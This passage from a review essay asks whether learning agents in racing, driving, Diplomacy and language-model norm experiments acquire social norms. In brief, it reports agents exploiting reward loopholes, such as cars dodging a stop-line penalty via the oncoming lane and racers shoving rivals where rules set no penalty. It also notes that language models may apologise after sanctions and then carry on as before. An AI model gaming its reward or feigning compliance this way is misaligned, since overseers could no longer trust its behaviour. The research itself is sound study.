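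A weak anchor is therefore enough to choose between conventions that give equal reward, such as driving on the left or the right. The agent stays restrained only if λ is large compared with the advantage it would give up. In this respect λ is another penalty weight, and a designer still has to decide how much a norm is worth.

In the tournament, Diplodocus planned as if players' values of λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own actions with 0.0001, the lowest value in that range. On a scale where the whole game is worth 1, an expected gain of 0.0005 would be enough to produce the 94 per cent in the example. Diplodocus used the human data largely to predict what other players would do and to find a good reply. Its success shows that understanding human conventions helps an agent compete, which is different from being willing to follow them at a loss.

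An agent can also play well against people without passing for one of them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that also negotiates in writing, won 20 of 24 games against people. Players who knew a program might be present could identify it reliably, though not perfectly.

### What people do and what they approve of

A policy that imitates people learns their violations as well as their norms. If most of the drivers in a recording exceed the speed limit, a policy trained to imitate them learns speeding as normal. An agent anchored to ordinary online racers would learn their divebombs along with their habit of leaving room. The data show that a driver lifted off the throttle, but not whether the driver did so to be fair, by mistake or to save fuel.

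Reinforcement learning corrects some bad habits if the reward discourages them. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the actions they had inferred from their recordings, cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time, mostly because of noise in the data. Their anchored agents left the road in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases in the training scenes. But a stronger anchor led to more driving off the road, so the agents still copied some of the errors. A violation that saves time and seldom causes a crash would be harder to remove, since both the reward and the anchor would favour it.

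A designer can add explicit rules to discourage such violations. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a model to copy expert driving in a simulator. They then trained it further, rewarding it for obeying three British Highway Code rules, on speed, following distance and giving way, and penalising it for departing from the expert's action. The share of rule checks it passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent, which removed about two thirds of the failures. The test used recorded scenes, and some of the original failures may have come from poor copying instead of faults in the expert's driving. The method also still relies partly on engineers, who had to choose the numbers that define a safe speed and distance.

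Averaging across people causes a different problem. Suppose half the drivers in a recording always hold their line in a certain kind of corner and the other half always yield. If nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes the two groups, the anchor learns to hold the line half the time. No driver in the recording behaves this way, and opponents would find the behavior hard to anticipate.

Learning from people's judgements keeps an agent from copying behaviour that people condemn, but judges disagree. The ten Gran Turismo players disagreed on more than a fifth of the comparisons. In the Diplomacy study, three experts reviewed anonymised games, and all chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to work with. But one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", another "very weak" and the third "very strong". They also disagreed about whether Diplodocus-High cooperated well. Each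 expert saw different games, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A racing series settles such disagreements by letting its stewards make the final decision. An engineer who collects opinions from players or test drivers has to decide whose opinions count and how to combine them. A different panel could produce an agent that follows different norms.

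## Does the same balance hold on public roads?

An aggressive car has less to gain on a public road than in a race, but it can do far more harm. A racing driver gains a place only if somebody else loses one. Most drivers on a public road just want to get through, and two who meet at a junction can both be content as long as one of them goes promptly. The people an aggressive car can hurt include pedestrians and cyclists, who have no protection and never agreed to take part in a contest.

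Too much caution also causes problems. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, point out that conservative self-driving cars hold up traffic at junctions and can surprise the drivers behind them. They cite an analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, which found that a human driver had hit the self-driving car from behind in 57 per cent of cases. They give no comparable figure for ordinary cars, so it is hard to tell how much the self-driving cars' caution contributed.

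Road users also rely on unwritten local customs. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of Via del Babuino in Rome, where residents cross calmly among the scooters and cars while tourists hesitate and then dash. Both groups are subject to the same traffic law, but the residents know what drivers will do. A car that yields about as often as people expect in one city may seem timid or aggressive in another.

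### Weighing another driver's interests

Drivers often brake to let another car turn or merge, although this costs them a few seconds. Schwarting and colleagues model this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to somebody else's outcome. They express it as an angle, φ, and calculate a driver's utility as

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

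| Angle | Name | What the driver tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | The other driver's reward |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both rewards |
| 0° | Egoistic | The driver's own reward |
| −45° | Competitive | The driver's lead over the other |

Suppose an oncoming driver can slow down to let a car turn left, which delays the oncoming driver by 2 seconds. If the turning car would otherwise wait another 6 seconds, the oncoming driver should yield when 6 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which is true for angles above about 18 degrees. If the road behind the oncoming driver is clear and the turning car would wait only 1 more second, the angle must exceed about 63 degrees. A prosocial driver yields in the first case and keeps going in the second. A constant angle can therefore produce behavior that depends on the situation, as constant penalty weights can in racing.

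Drivers cannot tell the car their angle, so the car has to infer it. Schwarting and colleagues first used recorded driving to learn reward functions that approximate what people value on the road. As the car drives, its program predicts the path another driver would take at each of several candidate angles. The closer a prediction is to the driver's actual path, the higher the probability the program assigns to that angle. The program then looks for a Nash equilibrium between the drivers' paths, and the car follows its own path from that equilibrium.

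In one simulation, a self-driving car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two egoistic cars kept going, as the self-driving car's program had predicted. A third, altruistic car slowed down and opened a gap, and the self-driving car turned through it. A more conservative program would have waited for the road to clear, which may never happen in heavy traffic.

### How well the angle predicts real drivers

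Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table compares the squared error of their predicted positions with that of a simple method in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars treated as obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
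| Game with the best constant angle for each interaction | 0.82 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.75 |

Allowing for the drivers' reactions to one another reduced the squared error by only 5 per cent. Most of the total 25 per cent reduction came from the angle. A 25 per cent reduction in squared error means the predictions were about 13 per cent closer in distance.

The estimated angle could change within seconds. In one merge, the driver in the through lane first appeared egoistic and left no gap, then dropped back and appeared prosocial, then appeared egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). Psychologists use social value orientation to describe a person's lasting preferences, which should not depend on the lane they are in. Part of what the angle measures may therefore be a driver's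 immediate intention, or the urgency of leaving a lane that is about to end. The angle still helps a car predict the next few seconds, but it is weaker evidence of the driver's lasting preferences.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the related objection that the formula needs separate rewards for each driver, but avoiding a collision benefits both. A driver who brakes only to protect his own car can therefore look considerate.

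Other researchers have used the angle to set how a self-driving car behaves. *RACE-SM* (2024) puts it in the reward function of an agent that learns to merge from an on-ramp, and *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses it to decide when a car should yield to a pedestrian. The second paper avoids searching for a Nash equilibrium because the computation takes a long time. Both papers consider only angles from egoistic to altruistic, which rules out competitive driving, although human drivers become more competitive when they merge.

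Somebody still has to choose the angle, and *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that neither extreme is best for traffic as a whole. Two completely altruistic drivers at a junction, for example, could each keep waiting for the other to go. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car could change its angle with the situation and become more competitive when it merges. A designer who did this would choose in advance where the car should press harder, as GT Sophy's engineers did when they switched policies after the start at Sarthe.

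### Learning to yield without human data

A car might also learn when to yield just by driving among other learning cars. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Without ever seeing human driving, the agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

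One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The program gave each agent its own random reward weights at the start of an episode so that they wouldn't all behave the same way. The table shows the main reward terms, where α is the random weight.

| Event | Reward | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
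| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning too sharply | −α per limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller reward terms encourage steady progress and keeping to the lane, and discourage reversing. The most reckless agent loses 1 point for a collision at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains at a single waypoint, while the most careful agent loses 4. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but cannot see anyone else's, so it has to judge from another car's movements whether the driver is likely to give way.

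The program also made some agents unreliable. Up to 5 per cent occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without relying on others' cooperation. GT Sophy's engineers had found that an agent needs practice against drivers who brake unexpectedly, and Gigaflow provided that practice automatically.

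The collision term applies no matter who caused the crash, like the any-collision penalty that made an early version of GT Sophy timid. Gigaflow probably helped to prevent this timidity by giving many agents small collision weights, requiring all of them to reach a destination, and giving their shared network an enormous amount of practice at driving close to others. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars merging from several motorway lanes into one still failed to merge reliably from the far lane, but after 90 million kilometres they all got through without incident.

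With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, the agents looked about five minutes ahead, compared with GT Sophy's ten seconds. Even with this longer horizon, a long wait reduces the value of later rewards. If an agent has 4 points of goal reward ahead of it, waiting 10 seconds at a red light loses about 0.13 points, while waiting two minutes would lose 1.3, more than the largest penalty for running the light. The researchers therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. The agents also waited at the longer lights that occurred in some tests.

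### What the driving tests show

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks, without any further training on them. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Gigaflow policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The researchers devised the combined score for Waymax themselves, but the policy also beat earlier ones on the underlying collision rate. It was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged the policy both at fault and able to avoid the crash in only five. They were assessing their own agent, without the independence of racing stewards.

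These results are strong evidence that an agent can learn skilled, safe driving without copying people, but weaker evidence that people would find it easy to share the road with the agent. nuPlan and Waymax use real maps and start from recorded traffic situations, while CARLA uses artificial maps and scenarios designed by hand. In all three, programmed rules control most of the other moving vehicles, and some pedestrians follow fixed paths. Nobody in these tests could notice that the agent gave way easily and start to take advantage of it.

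In a further test, the policy controlled 50 cars at a time and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every car had weights that favoured safety and perceived the other cars as slightly larger than they were. The test shows how well cautious copies of one policy drive together, but the result may not hold among other drivers. Racing drones that had trained together also avoided one another well, yet they crashed much more often among drones they hadn't trained with.

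The policy did learn to yield depending on how the other driver behaved, rather than having a fixed tendency to press or yield. At a left turn, it went ahead if the oncoming car gave way and waited if the car kept coming. It also moved aside for a car that cut in and went around one that stopped unexpectedly.

The policy scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained on human data and 0.72 for the recordings themselves. It did well at avoiding collisions but poorly at matching people's speeds.

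### Who goes first when nobody has learned the sign

Sisask and colleagues, whose cars learned on the map of Tartu, tested priority at junctions more directly. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of encounters. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

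Both cars ran the same policy, so they could avoid each other by any rule they shared, and they evidently used something other than the line. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first. If the car on the side road pulls out because the policy's own rule lets it go first, the two are following opposite conventions, as in the Hawk-Dove problem, and the human may have no time to react.

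The cars were inconsistent with pedestrians too. They stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, the cars stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind the person in 71 per cent and passed in front in 15 per cent. Passing behind avoids a collision and saves time, but a pedestrian may reasonably feel threatened by a car that approaches without slowing.

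Their reward function also had a loophole like those GT Sophy found. The program penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car had driven around the line in the oncoming lane.

In training with varied drivers, nearly half the collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so there is a limit to how much a careful driver can reduce the risk from a reckless one by being more cautious.

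Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One network learned from 57 years of driving and the other from 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Their cars did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax. A larger system might behave more consistently, but it could still settle on the wrong convention. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data or more explicit rewards.

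Later projects address other gaps. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and giving all its road users the same kind of movement. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and goals. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to agents that work from images instead of exact lists of nearby objects.

### Will pedestrians exploit cars that always stop?

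A pedestrian and a driver at a crossing play a form of Chicken. Millard-Ball (2018) argues in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* that self-driving cars will be risk-averse, so pedestrians will be able to "behave with impunity".

The argument depends on how much danger pedestrians face now, because they have less reason to wait for a car that is more likely to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once and loses 100,000 by being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 1,000 is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop, but should go if a self-driving car fails to stop only once in a million times.

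Millard-Ball expects this to slow self-driving cars down in busy areas, which could make them less attractive to passengers, but he does not think the outcome is entirely bad. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a Planetizen article adapted from his paper, describes a choice for cities between protecting traffic speeds with fences, fewer crossings and stricter jaywalking enforcement, and giving pedestrians more street space.

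Experiments support parts of this argument. In the one-lane bridge game, nearly everyone who met the cautious car forced it to give way out of turn. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle. The pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped pattern predicted by a game-theoretic model in which both sides repeatedly choose whether to give way as they approach each other. People seem to treat the encounter as strategic, as Millard-Ball's argument requires, but this does not show that they would take advantage of a whole fleet of cars day after day.

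*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) identifies the same risk in research. In five of the studies it covers (about 16 per cent), the car slowed down in every trial, so participants may come to expect this and step out immediately. In most of the other studies the car might or might not yield, so participants had to watch its movements or displays.

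None of these experiments reproduces a real street. A participant in virtual reality cannot be injured, and bullying a car in the bridge game saved only a few cents. Real pedestrians also have to recognise a self-driving car and trust that it has seen them, and some will wait out of courtesy or because the law requires it. Self-driving cars may also sometimes fail to stop, as those in Tartu did.

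If exploitation becomes common, a car has few acceptable ways to discourage it. The car in the bridge game deterred some people by retaliating in the next round. A car on a street will probably never meet the same pedestrian again, and it cannot threaten to keep going unless it would actually hit someone. However, it can yield more efficiently. According to the virtual reality review, a car that slows early and gently may be able to speed up again without stopping. The review also reports that people perceive late, abrupt braking as aggressive, even though the car is giving way.

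### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in 15 US cities, give some indication of how these problems appear in service. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after driving on California's highways for years. A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

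Two kinds of incident led to the ban, which took effect on 11 November 2026. Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 while officers were driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back.

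Waymo emphasised that the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and said it was working with the state to resume service. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was the state's second pause in freeway rides that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

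Trying to pass the police was aggressive in the sense used here, because the car tried to move ahead when everyone was supposed to stay back. Waymo cars have also been too cautious, for example when they stopped at intersections during a power outage. Making the cars bolder or more cautious everywhere would not solve both problems. The car behind the police may have failed to recognise a traffic break, since overtaking slow vehicles on a freeway is usually correct. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole fleet, which keeps meeting situations it has no script for.

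Nine days after the ban took effect, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update to correct how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow an officer's instructions. A reward function like Gigaflow's would give an agent the wrong incentive in that situation, because it penalises crossing the line at a red light even if an officer is waving the car through. Gigaflow's agents also cannot perceive gestures.

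Public accounts of the Waymo incidents describe what the cars did but not how the company trained them, so the incidents are not evidence for or against reinforcement learning. PlusAI, which develops autonomous trucks, does describe using the method. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls driving "a multiplayer game" and presents self-play as a way to practise rare combinations of events, such as a hesitant driver on a ramp, a second driver drifting out of lane and a third braking hard. This is the company's own account of its training, and it does not establish how well its trucks negotiate with people.

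The crash rate of deployed vehicles can look good or bad depending on which human drivers they are compared with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers across the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 kilometres in a narrower setting such as San Francisco. A fleet with one crash every 200,000 kilometres would have about four times the national rate but about one-eighth of the higher rate. Crash rates would also leave out the three cars on Highway 101 that drove into a construction zone without hitting anything.

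## What do these agents show about learning social norms?

A crash record cannot show whether a driver has learned a norm, because one driver may avoid contact only to prevent damage, while another with the same record does so because it thinks rivals are owed room. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how far such reasons belong in the definition of a norm, so whether GT Sophy learned a norm depends partly on which definition is right.

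### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained conventions as solutions to coordination problems. People face the same situation repeatedly, several ways of handling it would work, and everyone prefers to do what the others do. Driving on the left is one such convention. It needs little enforcement because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash.

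Racing etiquette partly fits this account. Drivers need some rule for who gets the inside of a corner, and more than one rule would work. Formula 1, for example, expected an overtaking driver to leave space at the exit in 2024 but not in 2025. However, a driver can gain by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it, because tapping the car ahead can spin it and let the driver take its place.

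The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) allows for this temptation. She argues that people follow a norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and to approve of following it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites her point that norms can change the structure of a game.

Suppose two drivers get 3 points each if both race fairly and 2 each if both barge. If only one barges, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Barging then earns a point more whatever the other driver does. Now suppose that drivers who expect fair racing shun anyone who barges, and the offender loses 2 points as a result. Barging against a fair rival now earns only 2 points, so fair racing is the best reply to fair racing. If everybody barges, nobody expects fair racing, so nobody is shunned and barging is still the best reply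 to barging. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the drivers reach depends on what they expect of each other.

Bicchieri's account fits etiquette among human racers well, since drivers expect room from each other and expect stewards to act if they don't get it. It fits GT Sophy poorly, because the agent's inputs describe the cars and track, not anyone's approval. People who follow a rule only if others do may feel free to break it when everyone else does, but when Sony AI trained agents among accident-prone rivals, those agents kept out of the way because contact had become more likely.

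### The case that racers learned a norm

Bicchieri's definition may be too strict for machines. Anagnou and Salge argue that definitions based on human psychology will miss norms that artificial agents maintain by other means. There is a good case that GT Sophy learned a norm, if we judge only by its conduct. In races against people, it backed out of one pass and held its line in another, under rules that nobody could write down exactly. MacAlpine and colleagues call these rules "soft" and expect that robots sharing space with people will also need to be able to follow such rules.

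The simplicity of the learning method doesn't settle whether the agents have learned norms either. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that children's early compliance and enforcement rest on general-purpose learning processes. Familiar behaviour makes an observer feel good and act in a friendly way, while unfamiliar behaviour has the opposite effect. A reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, questions how widely this account would apply. Female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, and the preferences spread into local traditions, so the flies would have norms too if conformity learned from others were enough.

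Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that assume nothing about what happens inside an agent:

1. The group's behaviour shows a regular pattern.
2. The pattern disappears if members lose the means to reward or punish each other, unless the same group maintained it in the past.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

The third test separates norms from other effects of competition. Trading firms compete to react milliseconds faster than their rivals, and every such market moves towards the limit of the available technology. By contrast, pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, but the prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs. Lap times resemble the trading case, because every driver pushes towards the limit of the car. Racing etiquette is more like the pricing case.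 The pricing algorithms also show that a norm can be bad for everyone outside the group that follows it.

GT Sophy passes the first test but has trouble with the second, because its engineers fixed its policy before each race. The stewards could slow its car but not change what it had learned. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for conduct maintained by an agent's training but not by its present community. They apply it mainly to language models, and say that multi-agent reinforcement learning works the same way, except that agents also affect each other's rewards during training.

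The racing drones that trained together may be closer to having a norm of their own. Each could ruin the others' flights, and they settled on racing lines that unfamiliar drones didn't share. But nobody has run the second and third tests on them.

### A price instead of a norm

A sceptic can reply that GT Sophy learned only when a place in the race was worth risking the contact penalty that engineers had set. Where the early fault rules mistakenly set no penalty, the agent pushed its rivals aside. A driver who understood the norm would have known that these shoves were unfair even though the rules did not penalise them.

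*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, shows how a price can differ from a norm. The study covered ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late pick-ups at those centres rose to about twice their earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The economists also considered that parents may have been unsure how the staff would react to lateness and taken the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen.

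Unlike those parents, an agent that knows all the rewards and penalties and cares about nothing else would not be late more often when a fine was added, and it would return to its old habits once the fine was removed and it had retrained. The racing results fit this pattern, since the agents that Wurman and colleagues trained with fewer collision penalties drove more aggressively. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring people's commitment to a norm by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, there is no sign that GT Sophy was committed to fair racing.

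However, the experiment is an incomplete test because the agents without penalties learned from scratch, like parents who had never heard that lateness was rude. A closer parallel to the day-care study would be to take an agent that already races fairly, remove its penalties and continue training it. If it kept racing fairly, that might show some commitment to fairness beyond avoiding penalties, but the agent might also just have stopped trying alternatives.

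### Agents that punish each other

GT Sophy never had to enforce the norm, whereas people both follow norms and enforce them. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to learn both.

Eight agents at a time collect berries on a grid for 1,000 steps. A berry is worth 4 points, but one of the 24 types is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats it, every berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent has usually eaten other berries, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous.

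A taboo makes the consequences of eating a berry come sooner. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the other agents' view, and they can fire a punishing beam at it. An agent loses 20 points each time it fires, and the target loses 35 if hit. If the target is an offender, the agent that fired receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The group as a whole loses 20 points on each justified punishment and 55 if the target was innocent. A justified punishment therefore leaves the group better off only if it prevents a poisoning that would have spoiled at least seven berries.

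Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with that taboo plus one on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. The taboo on the poisonous berry helped them learn to avoid it, and adding the silly rule helped more. Agents with two taboos broke them more often at first, but later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one.

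The researchers divided the training into ten periods. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the third and fourth (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), but the advantage did not last to the end. A likely reason for the advantage is that both kinds of offender looked the same, so the silly rule gave agents more practice at spotting one, aiming and firing. Some groups with only the useful taboo slipped back into punishing innocent agents, but groups with both taboos did not. A later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, connects this result to the many human rules about food, clothing and gestures that seem to have no purpose.

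The program still defined what was taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents had to learn the penalty for breaking a rule and the reward for enforcing it.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the rules open. Agents can zap each other for any reason, and all of them can see a record of who zapped whom and in what situation. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. The agent earns a bonus for a zap that matches the prediction and loses twice as much for one that doesn't.

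In one game, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. But half of them prefer red and half prefer green, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other game, the agents have to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each would rather leave the work to others. The researchers ran the first game 20 times and the second ten times, and compared the results with those of agents that had no motive to punish in line with the group.

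The groups with this motive coordinated better and earned more in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they punished. Some groups settled on a poor norm, favoring blue berries that no agent preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishment had reinforced themselves.

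These agents come closer to Bicchieri's account than GT Sophy does, because they predict what others will disapprove of. But the bonus rewards agents only for enforcing norms, and they comply mainly to avoid being zapped. They also depend on having a lot of information. In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than the baseline but worse than agents with the full record of sanctions.

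Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn local customs from other drivers' horns. In their experiments, sanctions are unambiguous to the agents, but a driver who hears a horn has to work out whether it is a rebuke or a warning.

### The theory of appropriateness

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a theory that gives rewards a much smaller role. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text. In their account, the brain takes the current situation and relevant memories and produces a likely continuation.

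In this theory, a convention is a pattern that people repeat mainly because of precedent. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that every "hello" in a person's memory is changed to "duck duck duck". The person would then start to greet people that way.

A sanction is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative if a customary pattern of sanctions, shared among strangers across a society, encourages it. The offender doesn't have to lose anything or even know about the sanction, because other people can learn from gossip. Some norms are explicit, like laws, and others are implicit, like how close to stand in conversation. People can agree on particular cases of an implicit norm without being able to state the rule. Much of racing etiquette seems to be implicit.

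GT Sophy would not count as following a convention under this theory, because it leaves room when doing so scored well in training, regardless of custom. Racing fits the theory better. Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can hold together without shared goals if it has ways to resolve conflicts, and in racing, stewards resolve conflicts between drivers who all want the same place.

Anagnou and Salge disagree with Leibo and colleagues about what a norm requires. They define norms so that disapproval can maintain one only if it affects something the agent acts as if it cares about, which they call a stake. Leibo and colleagues accept that their theory could be restated in terms of rewards, but consider their own version simpler. The difference matters for language models, which may apologise after a sanction, promise to change and then carry on as before. Anagnou and Salge would conclude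 that such a sanction had not affected any stake.

Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms if they recognise sanctions and complete patterns in much the same way as existing members. Two experiments from late 2026 tested language models in roughly the position of these newcomers.

### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar space with five to nine other agents. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how to queue, and a red X appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then complete new tasks without ever breaking it, first in the same layout and then in an unfamiliar one.

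| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| People | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figure overstates typical human performance because it uses the best result on each of 25 norms. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying it.

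The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It held to this inference for 56 steps, during which other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty. Most human participants reported relying at least as much on watching others as on their own mistakes. After Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms, its success on other norms of the same type rose from zero to at most 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

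The second experiment, in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), gave newcomers a practical reason to fit in. A small language model joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." Remembering earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, so the researchers added a separate module, often running on a stronger model, that edited the newcomer's messages to fit in.

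This helped, but the modules also copied personal quirks that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents quirks that would use up much of that limit if copied, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but most of the modules kept copying, and both accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply.

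Li and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they added an irrelevant habit to the background agents. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept perfect scores on six of the eight norms it had already mastered. These were the easiest norms for a strong model, so the two findings are compatible. A racing agent that learned by watching people would also have to tell etiquette from habit.

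Unlike the agents in these experiments, those in a 2025 study by Vallinder and Hughes, which Anagnou and Salge describe, competed with one another. Twelve copies of a language model decided how much to give each other, and only the better-scoring half survived to advise the next generation. Over ten generations, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while copies of GPT-4o became less cooperative. When agents could pay to punish each other, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. These models are now old. The researchers also told the agents to maximise their units, so the experiment shows how they pursued an assigned goal, not what they would care about without one.

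### A new track, a new steward, a changed rule

A racing agent that has learned a norm should be able to apply it in conditions it did not train for. The simplest change is a new track. In *NormGym*, language models did nearly as well when the layout changed, but the best reinforcement learning agent lost most of its limited success, even though the researchers had trained a separate agent for each norm over a million steps. The 2021 races don't show whether GT Sophy can apply norms on a new track, because its engineers used different reward weights for each track. A good test would put one policy on an unfamiliar track, check that it can drive there alone, and have stewards judge its races without knowing which cars it controls.

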